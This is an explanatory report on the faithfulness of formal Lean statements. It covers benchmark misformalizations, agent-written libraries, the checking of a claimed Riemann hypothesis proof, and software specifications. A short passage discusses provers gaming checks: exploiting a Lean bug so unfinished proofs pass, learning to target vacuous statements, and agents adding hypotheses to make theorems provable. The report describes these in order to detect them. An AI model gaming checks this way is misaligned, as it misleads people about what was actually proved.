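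Auditors can also misjudge a statement. One ProofNet exercise takes a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V and asks for a subspace U that T maps onto its entire range and that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T. The Lean version omits the assumption that V is finite-dimensional, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues call essential. But the theorem holds in any dimension because every subspace has a complement, so the Lean version is still true and is more general than the exercise.

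Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements to measure the effect on scores. Two provers had solved none of the originals; one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Repairing ProofNet's weakened statements lowered the provers' scores. These effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score does not show that a benchmark is sound.

PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition, does not seem to have had a full audit, but provers have found errors in it. *Maestro* (2026) describes a proving system that refuted 22 statements across several benchmarks, including two in PutnamBench. One of the two asks for a proof that if a power series f has coefficients that are all 0 or 1, and f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean conclusion is `Irrational (f 1/2)`, which Lean parses as a claim about f(1) divided by 2. A finite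 sum of powers of 2/3 has an odd denominator and cannot equal 3/2, so infinitely many coefficients must be 1. The series for f(1) therefore diverges, and Lean gives it the default value 0, which is rational, so the formal statement is false. Writing `f (1/2)` instead corrects it.

Careful human review does not remove all such errors either. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalized and reviewed theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for misformalizations. The models found mistakes in the formalizations of 11 papers (22%), and the developers confirmed and fixed these mistakes before release. In seven other cases, the published paper itself omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true.

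### Formal Conjectures

Errors are harder to find in statements of open problems, because nobody has a proof to test them against. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures is a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Experts in Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the collection, still reports 291 corrected misformalizations. The *Annals* paper gives 511 as of 2 October 2026, presumably because it counts them differently.

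The paper separates three sources of error. The translator may have misread a clear text, the text may have left a detail implicit, or the text may not say what its author intended. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician who has formalized solutions to many problems posed by Paul Erdős, gives examples of the first two. The Lean version of problem 480 had `m ≠ 0` where it should have had `n ≠ 0`. Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, exposed the slip by finding a counterexample. Problem 56 has a genuine counterexample in which one parameter is 212, but Aristotle found a trivial one with parameters around 2, because the conjecture had left a hypothesis implicit.

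Google DeepMind regularly has its prover AlphaProof try to prove and disprove statements in the collection, and the results mostly reveal misformalizations. Contributors also write short test theorems about each new definition, since a disproof of an easy special case suggests that the definition is wrong. These checks miss some errors. *h1* (2026) points out that the Lean version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, an open problem about spheres, omitted the assumption that the space is Hausdorff. Non-Hausdorff spaces provide counterexamples to the Lean version but are irrelevant to the conjecture itself.

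An audit of the 100 statements in the project's fixed benchmark found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven differ slightly from the source but are at least as hard, four are unprovable, and three are weaker than intended. The effect on scores is small, since the unprovable statements limit a perfect prover to 96% and the best published score is 68%. However, 43 of the 100 are simple tests or basic facts about definitions, so the error rate among the research-level statements is probably higher than 14%. AlphaProof refuted none of the 100 in its benchmark runs, including the four unprovable ones, so a failure to refute a statement is weak evidence that it is provable.

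To keep scores comparable, the project never corrects a released benchmark and puts repairs in the next version instead. Researchers who use the first version are therefore testing provers on statements with known errors.

Questions that ask for an answer as well as a proof create another difficulty. If the task is to find all numbers with some property, a prover could answer "the set of numbers with this property", which makes the theorem true by definition. *h1* does not count such solutions, but Lean accepts them, so someone has to decide whether the answer is informative.

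### Erdős problem 124

One night in late November 2025, Alexeev left Aristotle working on several open Erdős problems from the collection. By morning it had proved problem 124. The problem starts from whole numbers 3 ≤ d<sub>1</sub> < … < d<sub>r</sub>, called bases, with

1/(d<sub>1</sub> − 1) + … + 1/(d<sub>r</sub> − 1) ≥ 1.

The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. The bases 3, 4 and 7 satisfy the condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

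In the version that Aristotle proved, the powers include d<sup>0</sup> = 1 for every base, and this makes the problem easy. List the powers in increasing order, which for 3, 4 and 7 gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every positive integer is a sum of listed powers if each power x is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it. To check this, take any base d. The powers of d already listed are 1, d, …, d<sup>m−1</sup>, where d<sup>m</sup> ≥ x. Their sum is

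(d<sup>m</sup> − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

The condition on the bases implies that these sums total at least x − 1 across all the bases. So the criterion holds, and the claim is true for every positive integer.

Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had posed a harder version in 1996. They allowed only powers with exponent at least k, for a given k ≥ 1, and required that the bases have no common factor. This version excludes 1 as a power, so the argument fails at the first step. Alexeev wrote in December 2025 that this version still appeared to be open.

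The discrepancy was found within a couple of days. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a Lean forum discussion that Nguyễn (2025) started, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was correct. Less than three hours later, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, replied that Erdős had posed two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom often had to work out the most sensible reading of an ambiguous problem. The proof was also notably simple. Bloom compared its difficulty to that of a competition problem, and said that he had not seriously tried to solve the Erdős problem before posting it.

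The fault lay mainly in the source. Erdős changed the problem's hypotheses when he restated it in two 1997 collections, and the easier version follows that wording. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. The Lean statement also originally contained an extra hypothesis, added by mistake in translation, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a misformalization that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof, which puts too much of the blame on the translation. It also isn't certain that Erdős made a slip. Bloom thought he might have, but noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

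The repository now states both versions in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*. One theorem allows the power 1, with its solution credited to Alexeev and Aristotle, and another has the 1996 conditions. Finding the earlier, harder question required knowing the problem's history, because comparing the Lean code with the 1997 wording would not have revealed it.

### Wrong statements as training exercises

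A prover can learn from valid proofs of unfaithful statements, as Wu and colleagues' prover did in 2022. Even a false statement can be useful if the prover is also allowed to try to disprove it. Unprovable statements waste computing time, and a prover learns little from trivial ones, but neither kind leads to invalid proofs.

Vacuous statements carry more risk. A prover rewarded for proving many of them could learn to look for contradictory hypotheses before trying to prove the conclusion. Looking for contradictions helps find misformalizations, but on a faulty benchmark it would raise the prover's score without improving its mathematical ability. Provers have already exploited other weaknesses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on a Lean bug that let an unfinished proof pass as complete.

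The same data can be much more harmful to a translator, which is trained to produce the faulty statement as the correct translation of its source. Faulty statements are also a problem for evaluations. The score is supposed to measure how many of the original problems a system can solve, and a proof of a different statement is not evidence that the system can solve the original.

No comparable audit of a large machine-translated training set seems to exist. The evidence comes from small samples, such as the 150 Codex translations that Wu and colleagues inspected. These samples provide little information about the training sets that developers have since built with newer translators and filters.

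## Whole papers and famous theorems

A wrong statement in a benchmark invalidates only that entry. When a system translates a whole textbook or research paper, it also writes the definitions, and a wrong definition changes the meaning of every statement that uses it.

John Butcher's textbook on numerical methods for differential equations calls a matrix A stable if there is a constant C such that ‖Aⁿ‖ ≤ C for every n, where ‖·‖ measures the size of a matrix. In other words, the powers of A never grow beyond some fixed bound. Here are a faithful Lean version and one with the quantifiers swapped:

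```lean
def Stable {R : Type*} [SeminormedRing R] (a : R) : Prop :=
  ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ n : ℕ, ‖a ^ n‖ ≤ C

def StableWrong {R : Type*} [SeminormedRing R] (a : R) : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ C : ℝ, ‖a ^ n‖ ≤ C
```

In the second version each power can have its own bound, so every matrix is stable. The effect on a theorem depends on whether "stable" appears in its hypothesis or its conclusion. "If every eigenvalue of A has absolute value below 1, then A is stable" becomes trivial, because the conclusion always holds. "If A is stable, then no eigenvalue of A has absolute value above 1" becomes false, and the 1 × 1 matrix with the entry 2 is a counterexample.

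The false theorem could reveal the mistake, since it has no proof. But an agent that fails to prove it may add a hypothesis to the theorem instead of correcting the definition. If later theorems only conclude that something is stable, every proof succeeds.

A mistake in a theorem spreads less easily. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook, which covers vector spaces over the real and the complex numbers. ProofNet's Lean version covers only the complex numbers. If a later theorem about real vector spaces depends on this result, Lean will not accept the complex version, so the gap becomes visible. An agent might then restrict the later theorem to the complex numbers too, and Feng and colleagues warn that such errors can make whole sections of a theory unusable. But they cannot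 make a later proof invalid if Lean has checked the proof of every result it depends on.

### An audit of three agent-written libraries

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek and colleagues had agents translate Butcher's book into Lean and measured how many of the statements were faithful. One agent planned each step, another edited the code, and a third graded the progress, while a program blocked edits that did not compile. Mathlib has almost nothing on this subject, so the agents had to develop much of the theory themselves. They formalized and proved 84 of the book's 175 statements (48%) and left another 12 with incomplete proofs.

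The audit covered the resulting library, called OpenMath, and two that other groups had released: one from RepoProver, which had translated a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, and one from M2F, which had translated hundreds of pages of analysis. One judge compared each Lean statement with the English, and another compared the English with a back-translation of the Lean. Both counted a Lean statement as divergent if it did not imply the English original.

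| Library | Statements judged directly | Divergent, direct | Divergent, back-translation | Agreement between methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 95 | 42% | 40% | 72.6% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 25% | 26% | 74.7% |
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 18% | 19% | 78.4% |

Meek and colleagues also report that OpenMath contains no `sorry` and no added axioms, which is hard to reconcile with the 12 incomplete proofs. Either way, counting such gaps would not have revealed the divergent statements.

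The two methods agree on the totals better than on individual statements. They agreed on 78.4% of RepoProver's statements, a modest improvement on the roughly 70% expected if both had flagged statements at random at the rates in the table. For all but 30 of M2F's statements, the English was M2F's own description of the Lean code, so the figure for M2F mostly measures whether M2F was consistent with itself.

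Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the direct judge's verdicts on OpenMath. They agreed with all ten acceptances and with eight of the ten findings of divergence. If those rates held for all the verdicts, about a third of OpenMath's statements would be divergent, not 42%, although ten verdicts are too few for a precise correction. The judge also marked a theorem as divergent because the Lean version omitted some unnecessary hypotheses. The Lean version is stronger than the book's and still true, so it should have passed under the audit's rule.

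The confirmed cases fall into a few patterns:

- The Lean version covers only part of the source. One definition in the book introduces three related quantities, and the agents defined one.
- The Lean version has extra hypotheses, such as a bound on the norm of a matrix.
- The Lean version covers only particular values. A theorem about n × n matrices became seven theorems, for n = 1 to n = 7.

All of these make the result weaker and easier to prove, as one would expect from agents that had to prove each statement.

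Both of the judge's confirmed mistakes came from misunderstanding how Mathlib users write definitions. The agents translated stability as `PowerBounded M a`, which means that M bounds every power of a. The judge flagged this because the book only requires some bound to exist, whereas the Lean version requires a particular M. But a later theorem can recover the book's notion by writing `∃ M, PowerBounded M a`. To tell whether the definition is faithful, one has to check that later theorems do this rather than fix M in advance.

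The direct judge had the opposite problem with theorems. It received the Lean statement and the surrounding text of the book, but not the definitions used in the statement, so a theorem that relied on `StableWrong` could pass. The divergence rates count faulty statements, but may miss those that are faulty only because of a definition elsewhere.

Later proofs can expose a faulty definition or lemma, but only if they use it. Meek and colleagues checked how many of the dependencies in the textbooks also appear by name in the Lean code, and found 16 of 33 in OpenMath and 1,164 of 2,557 in RepoProver. They inspected 30 of the missing dependencies, and in 24 of them the proof used a Mathlib result instead of the project's own. Using Mathlib is good practice, but those proofs did not test the project's own version.

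Such projects have since grown. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that AxiomMath's agents turned about 7,654 pages of a reference work on algebra and geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean. The company wants other people and agents to build on this library, so a wrong definition in it could affect work far outside the project.

### Matching passages to code

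A verdict on a whole statement does not show which phrase is wrong or which earlier passage of the book determined that phrase's meaning. In Axler's exercise, for example, V is a vector space over **F**, which an earlier page defines as either the real or the complex numbers. Without that page, a reader cannot tell whether the version over the complex numbers is faithful.

Feng and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, FaithAlign, in which a model must link each part of the source to the corresponding part of the Lean code and label every link faithful or unfaithful. The input includes the relevant passages from earlier in the book, the Lean definitions that the statement uses, and any assumptions needed to settle an ambiguity. A part with no counterpart also gets a link, which is unfaithful if the part is a hypothesis missing from the Lean code and faithful if it is a harmless remark in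 the source. A statement counts as unfaithful if any of its links is unfaithful.

Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating 460 items with 4,982 links, a quarter of which involve context or assumptions. Of these links, 750 are unfaithful, affecting 296 items. These proportions do not measure how often translators make mistakes, because the items come from existing collections, some of which record known errors.

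GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, with an F1 score of 47.8% for locating and labelling the unfaithful links. The score gives only partial credit when a model selects too much or too little text, so it understates how often Astra detected a defect. On a measure less sensitive to text selection, Astra found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty items, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Correcting everything it reported would still leave an unfaithful statement in nearly all of the items with several defects. These percentages and the number of items in each group imply that Astra found the defect in about 71% of the items with only one.

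Context caused particular difficulty. Astra failed to match 68.6% of the defective links that involved it. Feng and colleagues also withheld the context and assumptions for 146 items, which made it impossible to decide whether 85 of them were faithful. The best model recognized that it couldn't decide in only 28.2% of these 85 cases and gave a definite verdict on the rest. A judge that sees only one sentence and one Lean statement will often have too little information, and its answer usually won't show this.

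### The Riemann hypothesis

For a single famous theorem, the definitions can come from a library that people have already examined. The Riemann hypothesis (1859) concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + …, and it extends in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all other zeros have real part 1/2. If true, this would give very precise information about how the prime numbers are distributed.

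On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from his four-page note. In it, Alpöge sketches a few of the ideas and writes that he and Claude had formalized the arguments "without assumptions". The proof was a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Alpöge had worked on the problem in earnest since 6 October and acknowledged that the proof used methods he did not fully understand.

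Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any result described as "checked in Lean". The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
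| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools found the proved theorem identical to Mathlib's |
| Is the proof valid? | Several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

Only the answer to the first question depends on people's reading. They did not have to read the 17 million lines, because the formal statement is very short:

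```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The first line names a claim (`Prop`) without asserting that it is true. The second takes any complex number s at which the zeta function is zero. The third excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, using n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and also excludes s = 1. The last line concludes that the real part of s is 1/2. Because `s.re` is a real number, Lean uses ordinary division, so `1 / 2` does not become 0 as it would for natural numbers.

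The condition `s ≠ 1` is a precaution. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib's construction gives about −0.98 there. Since this is not zero, the definition would mean the same without the condition.

Most of the content is in the separate definition of `riemannZeta`. Defining it as the infinite sum for every s would be a serious mistake. The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, so the function would take the default value 0 everywhere else. A zero at s = 0, for example, would make the formal hypothesis false.

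Mathlib instead constructs the extended function with integrals, and few readers could tell from the construction alone that it is right. But Mathlib also proves that `riemannZeta` equals the sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable at every complex number except 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, only one function on the complex plane without the point 1 has both properties. A reader who understands these two theorems can therefore trust the definition without following the construction, and the theorems are a far stronger check than a few numerical examples.

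### What a comparison tool establishes

A short definition in Mathlib doesn't help if a submission proves something else under the same name. In Lean, a file can declare a second `riemannZeta` inside its own namespace, and later uses of that name there will refer to the new function. A file can also change what notation means. Nobody could check millions of lines for such changes by eye.

The communities therefore wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement of the hypothesis. Comparator, a tool from the Lean Focused Research Organization (the nonprofit that develops Lean), compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library. It compares Lean's internal versions of the statements, with all notation expanded, rather than the source text. It also compares the definitions on which the statements depend, so a second `riemannZeta` would count as a difference.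 The proof checker con-leche has a similar function and gave the same result.

Such tools are already in common use. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that a comparator matched the theorem's statement to Mathlib's. Another tool, SafeVerify, checks whether one compiled file implements the theorems in a second file, according to the package index Reservoir. PutnamBench's maintainers have used it to check some proofs submitted to their leaderboard.

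A match shows that the submission proves the reference statement, but the reference can still be wrong. Comparator would have passed Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124, because Aristotle did prove the theorem as stated in the repository. There is better evidence that the reference statement is right for the Riemann hypothesis, because other people wrote Mathlib's definition before the proof existed, and experts had examined it.

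Alpöge's library has five main theorems, and the comparison tools matched all five to their stated targets. The theorems include versions of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that the theorems do not extend to wider classes of functions. The joint statement confirms only the wording of the original hypothesis, so anyone who relies on the other theorems should read their statements separately.

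### Checking the proof, and the false Collatz disproof

In July 2026, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture because of a bug in how its kernel checked the proof. Comparing statements would not have exposed the error, because the disproof would have passed even with the conjecture stated correctly. Such a bug can also do more damage than a single wrong theorem, since anyone who can use it to prove a contradiction can prove any statement.

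The proof of an unfaithful statement is valid, so every correct checker will accept it, and no update to Lean will change that. The remedy is to rewrite the statement and look for a new proof, rather than to run other checkers and repair the faulty one, as one would for a bug.

Slides from Lean (2026) list kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and describe a website where anyone can submit another. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one has a fault. Even independently written kernels would share any flaw in the rules they all follow. The checkers con-leche and con-ron address this with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

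Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of his checks of Alpöge's library. HeadTopics reports that nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three minutes. Lean4lean, the kernel written in Lean, accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after he raised a limit on the number of computation steps. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume the hypothesis. These checks used an exported copy of the proof that cannot run code, in case the source files contained malicious code.

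The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but according to *Гипотеза Римана*, Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the full export had not finished on 22 November. Someone else may have completed a run earlier. In any case, the official kernel also checks proofs during compilation, and the other checkers do not depend on it. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero".

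### Known equivalents and later versions

Mathematicians know many statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. One classical example is that the number of primes up to x differs from the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x by at most a constant times √x log x for all x ≥ 2. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also tested whether such statements could be derived from Alpöge's proof.

This version does not mention the zeta function. If someone proves it in Lean, the result does not depend on whether `riemannZeta` is the right function, and mathematicians can infer the Riemann hypothesis from it by the published equivalence. It uses definitions of prime numbers, an integral and a logarithm, which are easier to check. This approach requires a Lean proof of the statement about primes, not just a proof that it is equivalent to the zeta-function version. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen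 o 99,6 %* reports that people have verified some specific consequences for the distribution of primes, so part of this work exists.

The proof has also become much shorter. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge had conceded the original was "full of garbage". On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, working with Claude, released a 76,000-line version and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. They kept the five main statements, and the new proof passed independent checks. Shortening the proof does not affect faithfulness, since the theorems are the same, but people can now realistically study the code.

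Four days later, Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain number systems larger than the rational numbers. Its Lean proof relies on three published theorems that Axiom Math added as axioms without proving them in Lean. An independent check confirmed that the proof uses exactly these three, but Root.cz reported that people still had to verify that each one matches the theorem it cites. A mistake in an axiom would be worse than one in an ordinary lemma. If a translator makes a lemma too strong and therefore false, Lean rejects its proof, but Lean would accept the same false claim as an axiom.

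In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize for the problem. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules come from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). The mathematician James Maynard said that nobody yet fully understood the proof. This is compatible with the Lean verification, which shows that the theorem is true without explaining why.

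### The written argument and the code

Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper, and he later said that a claim about 250,000 pages of results had been a joke. Others have begun to supply the missing explanation. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, described the central argument in 15 steps, and two other accounts run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems did much of the work on the two long accounts, and no one has reviewed them in full. Lean cannot check them, so either could contain a step that is wrong or differs from the code.

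OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, announced in September 2026, came with a paper whose text does differ from the code. In the lemma that Bastounis and colleagues examined, each use of the estimate loses four derivatives in the text and five in the code. Three uses would take 12 derivatives according to the text and 15 according to the code. This makes no difference if the function has derivatives of every order, but it could break an argument that has only 12 available.

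Because of the mismatch, Lean has not verified the lemma as printed. The lemma may well be true, but a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere has to rely on the paper's own proof, and a referee cannot treat the Lean code as a check of each step in the text.

The mismatch doesn't weaken the Lean proof of the final theorem, because the proof relies only on the version with five derivatives. It also doesn't show whether the final theorem is faithful, which depends only on the theorem's wording and the definitions it uses, directly or through other definitions. A reader who wants to know what OpenAI proved can read those and skip the lemmas.

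This reading is harder for Navier–Stokes than for the Riemann hypothesis. The problem, as the Clay Institute describes it, can be solved by proving any one of four statements. Two are that smooth solutions always exist, one for ordinary space and one for a setting that repeats periodically. The other two are that solutions can break down in those settings. Each statement has conditions on the initial velocity, on any external force and on the solution itself. A translator has to get all of these conditions right, because a small change in one can turn an open problem into a much easier one.

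Mathematicians still disagree about whether OpenAI's theorem answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. De Moura responded to the general distrust by saying that the proof had passed checkers written by community members. He attributed the remaining doubts mostly to ethical objections to AI companies. His reply is a good answer to anyone who suspects a bug like the one behind the Collatz disproof, but it does not address the differences between the paper and the code or the dispute over the final statement. OpenAI does not seem to have published a response to Bastounis and colleagues.

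## Translating software requirements into formal specifications

A verifier can check that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what the program must do. As with theorems, it cannot check that the formal statement matches what people intended. Their requirements usually exist only in ordinary language, as a code comment or a sentence in a requirements document, and someone has to translate them.

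### The parts of a specification

A function's specification usually has a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which states what must then be true of the output. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) gives the example of a function that removes the element at position k from an array, counting from 0. The precondition is that k is smaller than the array's length. The postcondition has three clauses: the output is one element shorter, the elements before position k are unchanged, and each later element has moved one place to the left. Every clause is necessary. For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the correct output is [1, 2, 4, 5], but without the clause about later elements, [1, 2, 4, 4] would also satisfy the postcondition.

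An invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as an account balance never falling below zero. Programmers also write loop invariants, which hold each time a loop repeats. These normally help with the proof and are not part of the requirement. The verifier checks them, so a wrong one makes the proof fail, whereas a wrong postcondition can lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications, in which `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition. Verus adds similar features to Rust. In both, an SMT solver (an automatic prover for arithmetic, arrays and similar subjects) does the proving, and the programmer supplies only hints such as loop invariants. Ye and colleagues point out that these solvers cover a limited range of problems and their failures are hard to diagnose. Lean requires more explicit proofs,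 but it is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so one file can contain the program, its specification and the proof.

Postconditions don't suit programs that never finish, such as a traffic light controller. Engineers often specify these programs in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a run of the system as an endless sequence of steps.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G a` | a holds at every step from now on |
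| `F a` | a holds now or at some later step |
| `X a` | a holds at the next step |
| `a U b` | b holds now or later, and a holds at every step until then |

Suppose two processes share a printer. The formula `G (r0 -> F g0)` means that whenever process 0 requests the printer, it eventually gets it, and `G !(g0 & g1)` means that the two processes never have it at the same time.

### "Return the list sorted"

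An obvious translation of this requirement is that no element of the output is larger than a later one. Here it is in Dafny, with a program that meets it:

```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
{
  ys := [];
}
```

The method takes a sequence of integers `xs` and returns a sequence `ys`. The postcondition requires that no element of `ys` be greater than one that comes after it. The method body ignores `xs` and returns the empty sequence. Dafny accepts it because an empty sequence has no elements in the wrong order.

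Requiring the output to have the same length as the input would exclude this program, but not one that returns a list of zeros. Requiring the same values as well is still not enough, because it allows the output [1, 1, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3]. The output has to contain each value exactly as often as the input does, so that it is a rearrangement of the input. Dafny expresses this with multisets, which are sets that count repetitions:

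```dafny
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

With both conditions, each list of integers has exactly one acceptable output. In Lean, the conditions are `ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` and `ys.Perm xs`. The translation also puts the smallest element first, a choice the English sentence leaves open.

The wording leaves more unspecified when the elements are records. Suppose the requirement is "Return the customers sorted by age", and the input is Cleo (30), Ben (25), Ana (30). Ben comes first, but the requirement does not determine the order of Cleo and Ana.

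| Rule for ties | Ben, Cleo, Ana | Ben, Ana, Cleo |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | accepted | accepted |
| Keep the input order | accepted | rejected |
| Alphabetical | rejected | accepted |

Each rule is a defensible translation, but no two are equivalent. A specification that requires alphabetical order will reject correct programs if the author didn't care about ties. If the author had already sorted the customers by name and relied on customers of the same age staying in that order, a specification that allows any order will accept incorrect programs.

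Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, discuss a similar case from HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises. The task is to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of the 2 or removing both, and the programmer wanted to remove both. GPT-4 produced a postcondition for each reading. The one for the intended reading was:

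```python
assert all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)
```

This means that every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input. It settles the ambiguity, and Endres and colleagues count it as correct. However, an empty output list satisfies it, as it also satisfied the first version of the sorting specification.

### How requirements differ from theorems

A counterexample can reveal a mistranslated theorem, but a software requirement is not true or false. The closest equivalent of a false theorem is a specification that no program can meet, and the closest equivalent of a trivial theorem is a specification that useless programs meet. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of the second kind from FVAPPS, a collection of machine-written specifications. The task is to compute the smallest sum of money that wins every vote in an election, where some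 voters join for free once enough others have joined. The specification requires only that the answer is not negative, is at most the cost of paying everyone, and is 0 in certain simple cases, so a program that always returns 0 meets it.

Requirements also leave out facts about the particular situation, which a translator can't look up in a textbook. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a request to find a meeting day for David (free Monday or Tuesday), Emma (free Tuesday or Wednesday) and Alex (free Tuesday or Thursday). A language model's first translation included these facts but left out the implied fact that each person is unavailable on all other days. A solver could therefore treat everyone as free on Monday and propose Monday, although only Tuesday works.

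The right translation can depend on how people use the code. One function in a Java mathematics library is documented as returning "a new line with reversed direction", with no mention of precision. In experiments by Endres and colleagues, GPT-4 translated this as exact reversal, and the resulting postcondition exposed a real bug. The function kept only about ten digits, which caused errors far from the origin. For a program that draws lines on a screen, ten digits might have been enough and the same postcondition too strict.

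Mathlib supplies agreed definitions of "prime" and "compact", but no comparable library defines "valid date" or "active customer", so each project has to write its own. Even standard computing terms can be missing. Thakur and colleagues dropped a task about MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, because they found no popular hashing library in Lean. They also note that a specification of MD5 has to describe the computation itself, so it is nearly the same as the program.

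Some requirements contain an open mathematical problem. One task in their collection is to find the nth prime Fibonacci number. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such numbers, so nobody can prove that a program will find one for every n.

### Postconditions from code comments

Endres and colleagues' nl2postcond method prompts a language model with the comment that describes a function, with or without the function's code. The model returns an assertion in an ordinary programming language such as Python or Java. Programmers can run the assertion along with the program, so they don't need a verifier.

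In the main test, the models wrote ten postconditions for each of 164 Python exercises. A postcondition counted as correct if a reference program satisfied it on every test input. The assertion `True` would count as correct, so Endres and colleagues also measured how many faulty programs each postcondition caught. The table shows GPT-4's results when it was given only the comment.

| Instruction | Single postconditions that were correct | Exercises with a correct one among ten | Exercises with one that caught every faulty program |
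|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the function's behaviour | 63% | 88% | 61.6% |
| Capture one aspect of it | 77% | 96% | 26.2% |

GPT-4 was more often correct when it tried to specify only part of a function's behavior. For example, one exercise asks for a function that replaces spaces in a text with underscores, and runs of more than two spaces with a hyphen. GPT-4's attempt at a full postcondition was wrong. Its simpler one, which required only that the output contain no spaces, was correct but would accept a program that deletes the whole text. Nearly half of the 900 postconditions that the researchers classified included a check of the output's type, and these caught only 27% of the faulty programs on average.

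The models are now old, but the trade-off comes from the task, because a weaker specification is easier to get right. A success rate therefore means little without some measure of strength. Even the partial postconditions were useful in practice, as GPT-4 and the other models produced assertions that caught 64 historical bugs in Java projects.

### Temporal logic with parts that users can correct

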